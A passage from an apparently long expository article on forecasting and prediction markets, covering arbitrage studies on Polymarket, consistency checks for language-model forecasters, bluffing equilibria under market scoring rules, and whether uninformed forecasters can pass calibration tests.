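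The $40 million estimate probably includes many trades that weren't riskless. It counts an account's purchases as one trade if they were made within about an hour of each other, and prices can move in that time. It also counts trades even if they left out unlikely candidates.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter criteria. They counted a profit only if a trader bought a complete set of shares within ten minutes or used a Polymarket feature that converts some sets into cash before the event is settled. For the same year, they found $291,424 in profits, about 1% of the $29 million. Over their whole sample, which extends to events listed by the end of 2025, they found about $1.12 million, excluding a suspicious group of trades that produced another $382,000 in seven minutes.

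The conversion feature explains why some contradictions last. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will win. A NO share in A and a NO share in B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar plus a YES share in C pays the same, and Polymarket lets traders swap the two NO shares for that combination immediately. If the NO shares cost 55 and 60 cents and the YES share sells for 20, the trader makes 5 cents at once. Polymarket has no conversion in the opposite direction, so someone who buys all the YES shares for 97 cents must wait for the result. If that takes a year, she earns about 3%, which she might have earned as interest instead.

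The prices fit this explanation. In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 periods with a possible gain on the side that traders cannot convert and only 36 on the side they can. Of the 624 periods in their duration analysis, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Competition has also reduced the median profit per conversion, from about a dollar in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026.

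Riskless gains from trading the YES and NO shares of a single question may barely exist. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 40 cents as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents, so the two order books should mirror each other. Gebele and colleagues replayed more than 308 million messages from a week of trading in May 2026 and found only 20 mismatches, all of which looked like errors in the data feed.

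Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for riskless trades during 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. They found seven opportunities within single markets, which lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the time between their readings. They found another 290 across markets, where a bet on the favourite to win and a bet on the underdog to win or lose narrowly together cost less than a dollar. At least one of these bets must pay a dollar, because if the favourite loses, the underdog has won.

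The median return on these pairs was about 1%. In about three quarters of cases, the number of shares on offer limited the trade to an average of 14.8 shares, so a typical profit would have been about 15 cents. Most opportunities came near the end of games and closed within seconds. A trader also has to place two separate orders, and if only one goes through, she is left with an ordinary bet that could lose money.

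All three studies concern simple logical relationships between a few questions. They don't show how much money a trader could make from contradictions that are hard to find.

### Testing language models for contradictions

Incoherence can also help evaluate a forecaster before anyone knows the outcomes. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models logically related questions and measured how badly the answers conflicted. They treated each answer as a price set by a logarithmic market maker with b = 1 and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee by changing the prices, which is zero if the answers are coherent.

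For an event and its negation, with stated probabilities f and g, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)]

Two forecasters who believe f and 1 − g would make this gain under the logarithmic rule by averaging their log-odds. Answers of 0.6 and 0.6 give the trader about 4 cents, and answers of 0.5 and 0.6 give her 1 cent. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for failing a check at 1 cent because a model's answers vary slightly each time. The measure is stricter for answers near 0 or 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by ten percentage points, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they give the trader almost 6 cents.

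The researchers used ten checks. One tests whether a model gives the same probability when they rephrase the question. Another tests whether the model's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q if P happens, equals its probability that both happen. They tested versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on questions with known answers.

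Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately. On some checks, including the one with conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. Other checks correlated only weakly with accuracy, possibly because some are too easy to pass. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the checks for negation and rephrasing, but it fails the conditional one because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The correlation comes from a small number of models released in 2024, excluding any that did worse than constant guesses of 50%. It may not hold for more capable models whose answers rarely conflict.

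Paleka and colleagues built a system to remove the contradictions from a model's forecasts. It asks the model related questions and replaces its answers with the prices that the trader would choose. The new answers did better on the checks that the system was correcting for, but not on other checks, and they were no more accurate.

The dominance theorem guarantees a better total score across all the linked questions, but not a better score on each one. If a model assigns probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, changing both to 0.5 lowers its total loss whether or not it rains. But if it rains, the loss on the question about rain rises from 0.16 to 0.25. The guaranteed improvement is only as large as the trader's profit, so small contradictions leave little to gain.

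Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that will not resolve until 2028, so that people can evaluate long-range forecasts now. But consistency would be a poor basis for paying forecasters. A forecaster could choose any possible world, however unlikely, and answer every question as if she were certain of it. Her answers would never contradict each other, so she would receive the highest consistency score whatever happened.

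## How hard is it to compute a profitable bluff in a prediction market?

A market scoring rule, as described earlier, pays each trader the change in score when she moves the shared forecast. If she moves it from p to q and the outcome is x, she receives

s(q, x) − s(p, x)

The trader can't affect s(p, x), so if she trades only once, she maximises her expected payment by reporting honestly, as she would under the scoring rule alone. In their report on a June 2015 workshop, Chen and colleagues list the Good Judgment Project and the companies Inkling and Augur among the users of such markets at that time.

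A trader who can return later has other ways to make money. She can mislead the next trader and then profit by correcting his mistake. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) call this bluffing in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. She can also hold back what she knows until the next trader has revealed what he knows. The 2009 paper combines results that Chen and others published in 2007 with results that Dimitrov and Sami published in 2008.

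### A bluff about two coins

The simplest market with this problem has three trades, the first by Alice, the second by Bob, and the third by Alice again. In an example from *Gaming Prediction Markets*, each of them flips a coin that the other can't see, and they trade on whether both coins came up heads. Suppose the coins are fair, the forecast starts at 25%, and the market uses the logarithmic scoring rule and pays one dollar per unit of score.

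If Alice has tails, the event cannot happen. She earns 29 cents for certain if she honestly moves the forecast to zero. If she pretends to have heads, she moves it to 50% and loses 41 cents on that trade. But if Bob believes her and has heads himself, he moves the forecast to 100%, and Alice can earn an unlimited amount under the logarithmic rule by correcting it. Honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no trader can gain by changing only her own strategy.

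Chen and colleagues find an equilibrium with bluffing when Alice's first trade must either be honest or claim heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. If Bob has heads and sees a forecast of 50%, he suspects a bluff and moves it only to 75%. Alice then gains $1.39 by correcting him. If Bob has tails, he moves the forecast to zero and leaves her nothing to correct. On average, bluffing earns her 29 cents, the same as being honest.

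The bluff is not a safe misreport, even though Alice knows the event won't happen. She ends up 98 cents ahead if Bob has heads but 41 cents behind if he has tails. Her profit also depends on how much Bob trusts her.

Without the restriction, Alice can do better by not trading at first. Bob then moves the forecast to 50% or 0% according to his own coin, and Alice finally corrects it using both coins. The table shows the expected profits when Bob responds correctly to each strategy.

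| Alice's first trade | Alice's expected profit | Bob's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 21.6 cents | 34.7 cents |
| Bluffs a third of the time with tails | 28.8 cents | 27.5 cents |
| None | 34.7 cents | 21.6 cents |

The total is about 56 cents in every row because the forecast always starts at 25% and ends at the right answer, and the scores of the forecasts in between cancel out. Alice therefore earns more only if Bob earns less.

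### Substitutes and complements

Alice does best to wait because the coins are complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. A trader can earn 21.6 cents by knowing one coin and 56.2 cents, more than twice as much, by knowing both. Private information of this kind is called a signal. Two signals are substitutes if they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, usually because they partly overlap.

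Chen and colleagues illustrate substitutes with a batch of products made from either good or bad materials. Each product has a 1% chance of breaking in its first month if the materials are good and a 10% chance if they are bad. Alice and Bob each own one of the products, and the market is on whether the materials were good or bad. Suppose good and bad materials are equally likely at the start.

Knowing whether one product broke is worth 2.24 cents on average, and knowing about both is worth 4.42 cents, slightly less than twice as much. Alice therefore expects 2.24 cents if she trades honestly at once, but only 2.18 cents if she waits until Bob has traded.

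Bluffing is also unprofitable here. If Alice's product broke, she expects 38.9 cents from honestly raising the forecast of bad materials from 50% to 91%. If she pretends that it survived, she lowers the forecast to 48% and expects a total of 37.6 cents from that trade and her later correction of Bob's forecast. Given that her product broke, Bob's has a 9.2% chance of having broken too, compared with the 5.3% he would infer from her false trade. He is therefore more likely to raise the forecast himself than her trade implies, which leaves her less to gain from correcting it.

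Each of the two examples represents a general case. The products are conditionally independent, which means that once we know the materials, learning that one product broke doesn't change the probability that the other did. Chen and colleagues prove that with such signals and the logarithmic rule, the only equilibrium is for every trader to report honestly at the first opportunity, provided that every signal is informative and no two of a trader's signals lead to the same belief. This holds for any number of traders and any fixed number of trades.

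The coins are independent before anyone knows the outcome. Votes in an election may be similar, since each voter knows her own vote and the result depends on all of them. Chen and colleagues show that when signals are independent, honesty is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once, again apart from some degenerate cases. Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) find in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* that traders then compete to reveal their information last. If Alice's last trade comes after Bob's, she reveals her information only once he has finished trading.

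Some papers, including *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022), use "substitutes" to mean conditionally independent signals and "complements" to mean independent ones. In *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Chen and Waggoner give broader definitions that also depend on the scoring rule. They prove that traders whose signals are strong enough substitutes reveal everything immediately in every equilibrium, while traders whose signals are strong enough complements delay as long as possible. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2023) relies on conditionally independent signals to encourage honesty even when nobody will learn the outcome.

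### Paying less for later trades

To discourage delay, Chen and colleagues propose reducing the payments for later trades. In their analysis with two traders, gains and losses shrink by a factor δ each time both have traded. In the coin example, waiting then earns Alice 34.7δ cents. If δ is below 0.62, this is less than the 21.6 cents she earns by being honest.

Discounting doesn't make honesty an equilibrium in this example. If Bob trusted Alice completely, she could still earn an unlimited amount by correcting a forecast of 100%. But Chen and colleagues prove that two traders with independent signals, taking turns with no fixed end, must eventually reveal what they know. In every equilibrium, the expected distance between the market's forecast and the forecast based on both signals shrinks exponentially. Without discounting, no equilibrium reveals everything after a finite number of trades.

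The guaranteed speed depends on how complementary the signals are. Dividing the sum of their separate values by their joint value gives a coefficient of 0.77 for the two coins. If the coefficient never falls below 0.75 as trading continues and δ is 0.9, the bound on the distance falls by a factor of 1.75 about every 11 trades. A smaller δ makes the bound fall faster but also reduces the reward for information that traders learn late.

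### When Alice should reveal only part of what she knows

Many signals fit neither of the two general cases. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, give a numerical example in which Alice and Bob each have one of two possible signals. The probability of the event depends on both:

| | Bob has signal 1 | Bob has signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
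| Alice has signal 1 | 70% | 83% |
| Alice has signal 2 | 70% | 9% |

Before anyone trades, the probability is 45%. Alice believes 73% if she has signal 1 and 24% if she has signal 2.

Her best strategy is to be honest about signal 2 only 82% of the time, by moving the forecast to 24%. Otherwise she moves it to 64%, as she always does with signal 1. When Bob sees 64%, he doesn't know which signal she has, so he can't tell whether his own signal 2 is good news or very bad news. He moves the forecast to only 53%, and Alice can profit by correcting it. (The printed strategy has Alice's two signals the other way round, which would make it less profitable than honesty with the printed probabilities.)

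Under the logarithmic rule, this strategy earns Alice 14.0 cents on average, compared with 12.7 cents from honesty and 11.9 cents from waiting. Bluffing with signal 2 is still risky, because if Bob has signal 1, he correctly moves the forecast to 70% and she can't recover what she expected to lose on her first trade.

The example also shows that the simple coefficient can't always identify the best strategy. The signals are worth 12.7 and 10.6 cents separately and 22.5 cents together, which is less than their sum, so they are substitutes by that measure. Honesty is still not optimal, because Bob's signal can lose more value when he knows part of Alice's information than when he knows all of it.

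### Turning the market into a problem of persuasion

To find Alice's best strategy, we only need to decide what her first trade should reveal. Bob trades once, so he reports what he believes after seeing that trade. Alice can't profit from any later trade after her final one, so she reports her true belief then too. If she can work out Bob's signal from his trade, their total expected profit is fixed, so she maximises her own by minimising Bob's.

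Let G be the convex function from the Savage representation. Write S for what Alice's first trade reveals and B for Bob's signal. Bob's expected profit is then

E[G(forecast from S and B)] − E[G(forecast from S)]

This is how much his signal adds to the expected score once S is known. If Alice reveals nothing, the second forecast is the starting one. If she reveals everything, both forecasts reflect her signal.

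The calculation assumes that Bob knows how Alice chooses what to reveal. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore study a version of the game in which she announces a strategy in advance and has to follow it. They argue that this is reasonable if the market is repeated, because other traders would eventually learn to interpret her trades.

*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that even without the advance announcement, the market has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice follows almost the same strategy. No trader can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. If Bob expected Alice to use a worse strategy, she could secretly switch to the best one, and Bob would misinterpret her trade. He would then earn less than if he had known about the switch, and she would gain the difference.

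This turns the market into a problem of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In such a problem, a sender commits to a way of revealing information to influence a receiver's decision. Here the receiver is an imaginary decision-maker, and G gives their best expected payoff at any forecast. Bob's profit is the amount by which his signal raises this payoff, and Alice chooses what to reveal so that his signal raises it as little as possible.

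Alice has a problem if she can't infer Bob's signal. Suppose the market predicts whether two fair coins will differ. Neither coin alone helps predict this, so if Alice reveals nothing, Bob leaves the forecast at 50% and nobody earns anything. In the version with announcements, Alice can send a message about her coin that is right 51% of the time. Bob then moves the forecast to 51% or 49%, which reveals his coin, and Alice collects almost all of the 69 cents available. Kong and Schoenebeck show that a similarly small change to her strategy always solves the problem.

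### Algorithms for the three-trade market

Kong and Schoenebeck found the first efficient algorithm for approximating Alice's best strategy. They prove that she never needs more messages than she has possible signals. The algorithm describes each message by the probability that Alice sends it after seeing each signal. It lists every combination of these probabilities in steps of ε and calculates how much Bob would earn after each message. It then uses linear programming to choose the set of messages that minimises his total expected profit, while requiring the probabilities for each signal to add up to 1.

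If Alice has T possible signals, the linear program has (1/ε + 1)ᵀ variables. With steps of one percentage point, that is 10,201 variables for two signals and more than ten billion for five. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time only if T is fixed. The algorithm also requires G to be a sum of terms, one for the probability of each outcome. Each term must be zero at probabilities 0 and 1 and must not change too abruptly near them. The logarithmic and quadratic rules meet these conditions, possibly after a harmless change of scale, but the spherical rule does not.

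Anunrojwong and colleagues replace these conditions with a weaker one. For nearby forecasts x and y, the difference between G(x) and G(y) must be at most α|x − y|^β, for some positive α and some β between 0 and 1. This covers almost any reasonable scoring rule, including the spherical rule. They also solve two cases in which Alice may have many signals.

In the table, a is the number of Alice's signals, b is the number of Bob's signals, and m is the number of outcomes. The symbol δ is now the permitted error in Alice's profit, and L is a bound on the size of G.

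| Result | What must be fixed | Scoring rule | Solution | Running time polynomial in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Schoenebeck | a | Separate, smooth terms | Approximate | b, m, 1/δ |
| Anunrojwong and colleagues | a | Weaker smoothness condition | Approximate | b, m, 1/δ, L |
| Anunrojwong and colleagues | b and m | Weaker smoothness condition | Approximate | a, 1/δ, L |
| Anunrojwong and colleagues | b | G has k flat pieces | Exact | kᵇ, a, m |

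The exact algorithm treats each flat piece of G as one action for the imaginary decision-maker. A message then matters only through the action it leads to without Bob's signal and the action it leads to with each signal he might have. With k pieces and b possible signals, Alice therefore needs at most k^(b+1) messages. For ten pieces, that is 1,000 messages if Bob has two possible signals and 100 billion if he has ten.

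The same algorithm can test whether the signals are strong substitutes, strong complements or neither. But a rule with flat pieces offers only k choices of payment, so it isn't strictly proper. The exact algorithm therefore doesn't cover the quadratic or logarithmic rules, which are strictly proper.

### The unsolved cases

Neither paper gives an efficient algorithm for the case where both Alice and Bob may have many signals. Under ordinary smooth rules, the problem remains open even when Bob has only a few signals, if Alice has many and there are many outcomes. The problem also becomes harder to analyse if Bob gets another turn. The results for three trades usually extend to longer markets when the signals are strong substitutes or complements. In other cases, Anunrojwong and colleagues say that even a fourth trade could require new methods.

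Nobody had proved that these cases are hard by 2020, when Anunrojwong and colleagues listed an intractability proof for this game as an open problem. They also didn't know whether testing for substitutes is tractable in general. The #P-hardness of pricing linked bets doesn't settle either question, because it concerns the operator's calculations rather than the trader's strategy.

Even if finding the best strategy is proven hard, Alice might still be able to bluff. If she has the joint probabilities in a table, she can calculate any strategy's expected profit by summing over the table's entries. In the example with two signals each, she could find a nearly optimal bluff by trying every whole percentage. When a signal consists of many separate facts, the obstacle is the size of the table, which grows exponentially with the number of facts.

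Alice also needs to know the probabilities in the table and be confident that Bob knows them too, because all these algorithms assume that both traders agree on them and that Bob draws the right conclusions from her trades. If he ignores her first trade, a bluff may lose money. Experiments and field studies have found mixed evidence on whether traders can manipulate prediction markets, according to Chen and colleagues, but those studies looked at markets where traders bet against one another rather than against an automated market maker.

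## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a statistical test?

A client may judge a forecaster by a pass-or-fail test of her record instead of paying her by a scoring rule. The usual test is calibration, which she passes if it rained on about 70% of the days when she said 70%, on about 20% of the days when she said 20%, and so on. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the subject, mentions that Philip Tetlock used this test on political and economic pundits. The optimists among them gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time.

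To measure calibration, take each probability the forecaster used, square the gap between it and the frequency of rain on those days, and average over all days. This calibration score is one part of her average quadratic loss. The other part depends on how much the weather varied among days with the same forecast. Suppose it rains every other day:

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Average quadratic loss |
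|---|---|---|
| 100% on rainy days, 0% on dry days | 0 | 0 |
| 50% every day | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on rainy days, 10% on dry days | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Foster and Hart (2023) compare the first two forecasters. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only one can tell when it will rain. The third is much more useful than the second but has a worse calibration score.

### Staying calibrated whatever the weather

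A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't be sure of being calibrated. An opponent who controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The frequency of rain would then differ from each forecast by at least 50 percentage points, giving a calibration score of at least 0.25.

The forecaster can solve this problem by randomising her forecasts, as Foster and Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The opponent may know her method and all her past forecasts, but not the result of today's random draw. Her calibration score then approaches zero with probability 1 on every possible sequence, even if she knows nothing about the weather.

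Their later survey proves a slightly weaker version by treating forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the opponent:

1. Fix the number of days t, and let the forecaster use only the probabilities 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The opponent picks one of the 2ᵗ weather sequences. The forecaster picks a rule that gives a forecast for every possible history. She loses her calibration score and he gains it.
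2. Suppose the opponent has to announce his strategy first, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and report it to the nearest allowed value.
3. These forecasts are almost calibrated. Rounding changes them by at most 1/(2k), and over many days the frequency of rain comes close to its average probability. With k = 10, rounding adds at most about 0.0025 to the score.
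4. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who can randomise does as well by committing first as by hearing the opponent's strategy first. So a single randomised rule gives the forecaster the same low expected score against every sequence.

This proof doesn't show how to find the rule. With ten days and eleven allowed forecasts, the forecaster has more than 10¹⁰⁶⁵ rules to choose from, not counting random mixtures of them.

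But she doesn't need to search. She can use a simple method, similar to one Foster published in 1999, and randomise between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained three more times than expected on her 40% days and two fewer times than expected on her 50% days. She now says 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5. Rain would worsen her record at 40% but improve it at 50%, and dry weather would do the reverse. With these odds, the two effects almost cancel whether or not it rains. She can always find such a pair, or a forecast with no error so far, because it can't rain on fewer than 0% or more than 100% of days.

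Calibration takes time, however. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025), the 1998 result keeps the sum of the unsquared gaps between expected and actual rainy days to order T^(2/3) over T days. At that rate, making the average gap ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many days. Later researchers have improved the rate slightly, but no method can guarantee a sum that grows more slowly than about T^0.54.

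If this forecaster were honest, she would say that she doesn't know. Her false forecasts are safe in a slightly weaker sense than before, because an unlucky draw can still make her fail. But they can be safer than sincere ones. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% every day, and says so, will fail if it rains on only half the days, while the forecaster who randomises will probably pass.

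### Stricter tests

A client can look for patterns that calibration misses. Suppose the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry days. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. But she fails if the client checks only the days that follow two dry days, because it always rains on them.

Adding more checks of this kind doesn't solve the problem. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that an uninformed forecaster can eventually satisfy every check on a countable list. The list can include every rule a computer could use to choose which days to check.

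Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the argument beyond calibration. He proved that if a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it with probability at least 1 − ε, then an uninformed forecaster can also pass it with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the weather.

The simplest case is a test of a rain forecast for a single day. If informed forecasters must pass 95% of the time, someone who says 50% has to pass whether or not it rains. If either outcome made her fail, she would fail half the time when the true chance was 50%. Anyone can therefore pass by saying 50%.

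For longer tests, Sandroni uses the same kind of game. If the opponent announces the odds of each weather sequence, the forecaster can report the probabilities they imply. This makes her an informed forecaster, so she passes with probability at least 1 − ε. The minimax theorem again gives her a randomised strategy that works without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't stop her from passing if she knows how likely the client is to use each possible test, because a random choice among valid tests is itself a valid test.

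### Tests that she cannot pass

One way to catch an uninformed forecaster is to ask for a complete theory at the start, including what she would forecast after weather that never occurs. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that rarely rejects the true theory and that no strategy for choosing theories at random can reliably pass. In another paper, they give a version that rejects a bad theory after finitely many days but never formally accepts a good one. Foster and Vohra caution that rejection may take an extremely long time.

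Most forecasters give only one forecast at a time. If a test uses only those forecasts and the actual weather, removing the deadline doesn't help expose an uninformed forecaster. Shmaya proved in 2008 that an uninformed forecaster can pass every such test that informed forecasters pass, if the test is a Borel function. Practically any test that someone could write down meets this condition. The known exceptions depend on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians prove that a set exists without describing it.

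The client can do better if he already knows something about how the data arise. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, assume that the order of outcomes doesn't affect their joint probability, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. They construct a test that uses only the forecasts actually made and that an uninformed forecaster cannot manipulate. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, identifies exactly which sets of candidate probability laws make such testing possible. The best tests compare the forecaster's predictions with those of a hypothetical outsider who starts with a prior over the candidate laws and updates it by Bayes' rule. But an honest expert may fail if the true law isn't among the candidates.

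Comparing several forecasters also helps if at least one of them is informed. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking whether each forecaster is calibrated on the days when the others gave particular forecasts. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if no forecaster is informed, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts, without coordinating.

A proper scoring rule can show which of two forecasters did better, but not whether either knows the true probabilities. An average quadratic loss of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect for a fair coin, but it is a poor result if it rains exactly every other day, because that pattern is predictable. To set a pass mark, the client would have to know how predictable the weather is.

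### Making the test too hard to manipulate

Sandroni's theorem allows the uninformed forecaster unlimited computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) shows that she may need an unrealistic amount.

Fortnow and Vohra start with a test that takes somewhat more computing time than the forecaster's method. The tester runs the method in advance to find a weather sequence in which the method gives each day's weather a chance of at most one half. Everyone passes unless the weather follows this sequence and their forecasts gave the whole sequence a probability below, say, 5%. An informed forecaster fails only if something with a true probability below 5% happens, so she passes at least 95% of the time. But if the weather follows the sequence, the method fails, because after five days it has given the sequence a probability of at most 1 in 32. They extend this to a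 single test that catches every method within a given time limit, once the record is long enough.

Their second test is quick to run but hard to manipulate. It treats the record of rainy and dry days as a string of ones and zeros that may encode a number followed by its prime factors. A forecaster fails only if the factors are correct and the forecasts gave them a probability below ε once the number was known. Each number has only one correct factorisation, so an informed forecaster fails with probability less than ε.

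For example, suppose the record starts with 8,051, which is 97 × 83. Together, the two factors take 14 binary digits. A forecaster who says 50% for each digit gives the correct factors a chance of 1 in 16,384, so she fails the test when ε = 5%.

Someone who could pass this test on every sequence could also factor any number. We would show her the digits of the number, ask her to forecast the next digit, and draw a digit at random according to her forecast. We would then tell her that this digit had occurred, ask about the next one, and so on. Since she gives the correct factors a probability of at least 5%, we would find them within about 20 attempts on average, and we could check each attempt by multiplying.

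The defence therefore relies on the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard. Many cryptographic systems rely on it too, but nobody has proved it, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently. (Foster and Vohra's survey suggests that the uninformed forecaster would need exponential time, but known factoring methods are faster than that.)

A third test relies on a weaker assumption and uses problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory but no time limit. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. For any problem in PSPACE, a powerful "prover" can convince an ordinary computer that the answer is yes by answering a series of random questions.

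In this test, the record encodes such a conversation. A forecaster fails if the prover's answers were convincing and her forecasts treated the questions as unpredictable but gave the answers too low a probability. An informed forecaster rarely fails, because only one set of answers can convince the computer, except on a few unlucky questions. To pass on every sequence without information, a forecaster would have to generate the prover's answers herself, which would let her solve the hardest problems in PSPACE.

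### Does the computational defence work in practice?

These tests work only if the data might encode the solution to a hard problem, and Fortnow and Vohra acknowledge that their proofs allow nature to be very complicated. Real rainfall data is unlikely to contain the factors of a large number, so almost everyone would pass the factoring test on it, including someone who knew nothing. The test also doesn't make calibration harder to achieve, since that takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Fortnow and Vohra's suggestion that Sandroni's theorem has "little relevance" to practical testing therefore seems too strong.

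They point out that even simple processes can produce data that is hard to forecast. A process could choose two large primes at random, reveal their product, and then reveal the primes. This process is easy to run, but a forecaster who could pass the factoring test on its output could also break many cryptographic systems.

Chung, Lui and Pass (2013) give the main reply in *Can theories be tested?*. They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm generates the weather, an uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass every polynomial-time test that informed forecasters pass. If factoring is hard, this result can't cover the two-primes process, because even someone who knew exactly how that process worked couldn't quickly calculate the chance of the next digit from the digits already revealed. Computational limits therefore protect the client only when the data depend on a secret or on calculations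 that the forecaster can't reproduce.

In *Expressible inspections*, Hu and Shmaya (2013) drop the time limits and require only that a computer program could carry out the test and the forecaster's strategy. They find a test that true experts pass with high probability and that no computable strategy can manipulate.

### Offsetting earlier errors

Calibration tests may also give forecasters who do know the true probabilities a reason to hide them, if they want the lowest measured error.

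The most common measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups the days by the probability the forecaster gave, finds the gap in each group between the number of rainy days and the number her forecasts implied, and adds up the gaps. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three days. Day 1 is equally likely to be rainy or dry, day 2 is certain to be dry, and day 3 is certain to be rainy.

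| Strategy | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Strategic, after rain on day 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Strategic, after a dry day 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The strategic forecaster says 50% on day 1, sees the weather, and says 50% again on a later day when she knows the opposite will happen. Her two 50% forecasts cover one rainy day and one dry day, so they are perfectly calibrated.

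If the three-day pattern repeats 100 times, an honest forecaster's total error averages about 4, while the strategic forecaster's is always zero. Her misreports are profitable and safe in every outcome. They also double her quadratic loss, from 0.25 to 0.5 every three days.

When a forecaster makes all her forecasts at once, she can reduce ECE by reporting their average. Suppose a doctor believes that four patients have a 35%, 45%, 55% and 65% chance of being ill. Her forecasts are all different, so ECE treats each patient as a separate group. If only the last two patients are ill, honest forecasts give a total error of 1.6, but reporting 50% for everyone gives an error of zero. If all four are ill, both approaches give an error of 2.

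Averaging predictions across groups never increases expected calibration error (ECE), because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group but not between groups. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, whatever the outcomes, averaging also never increases any of the calibration measures known before it. A doctor who wants to look calibrated can therefore report average risks, hiding which patients are most at risk, without scoring worse on any of these measures.

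Smoother measures reduce the incentive to misreport but don't remove it. The smooth calibration error is the largest value of

Σ f(pₜ)(xₜ − pₜ)

where pₜ is the forecast for day t, xₜ is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and f is any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope of at most 1 in either direction. Similar forecasts have similar values of f, so the measure groups them almost as if they were the same.

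Suppose the forecaster predicts 10,000 fair coin tosses. If she honestly says 50% each time, her smooth error is about 40 on average. She can reduce it to roughly 10 by saying 52% whenever heads have come up more often than her forecasts implied, and 48% whenever less often. This is profitable but not safe, since honest forecasts would have zero error if exactly half the tosses came up heads.

Haghtalab and colleagues show that whenever events are independent and their probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, an honest forecaster's smooth error grows at least in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep hers to a power of log T. The gap can be larger for ECE, where an honest forecaster's total error may grow in proportion to T while a strategic forecaster has none.

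A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, and its score depends on more than calibration. A forecaster who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin is calibrated, but her average quadratic loss stays at 0.25 no matter how many tosses she predicts.

### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by calculating the smooth error on a random subset of days that includes each day with 50% probability, and averaging over all subsets. The forecaster can no longer count on cancelling an earlier error with a later one, because a subset may include only one of those days.

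In the three-day example, honest forecasts now have an expected error of 0.25, because day 1 counts half the time. Strategic forecasts also have an expected error of 0.25, because half of the subsets contain exactly one of the two days with a 50% forecast. The two expected errors remain equal if the pattern repeats.

In general, honest forecasts have an expected error of at most a constant times the lowest that any strategy can achieve, and the constant doesn't depend on the number of days, T, or on how the weather behaves. A forecaster may still be able to reduce her error by some fixed percentage by misreporting. A low error also doesn't prove that she knows anything, because an uninformed forecaster can keep this measure to order √T on every sequence, even without randomising. A perfectly informed forecaster of fair coin tosses can't achieve a lower order.

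Qiao and Zhao want a measure that also limits how much any decision maker could lose by trusting the forecasts instead of the best single forecast for all days. An older measure, U-calibration, does this, but it encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty.

Limiting the losses of people who act on forecasts provably conflicts with rewarding honest forecasters. Suppose an error measure limits these losses and also gives an error of only order √T to someone who forecasts 50% for each of T fair coin tosses. Then in some cases an honest forecaster has an error of order T, while a strategic one has an error of order √T. The conflict arises because a tiny change in a forecast can change a decision, for example when someone takes an umbrella only if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%.

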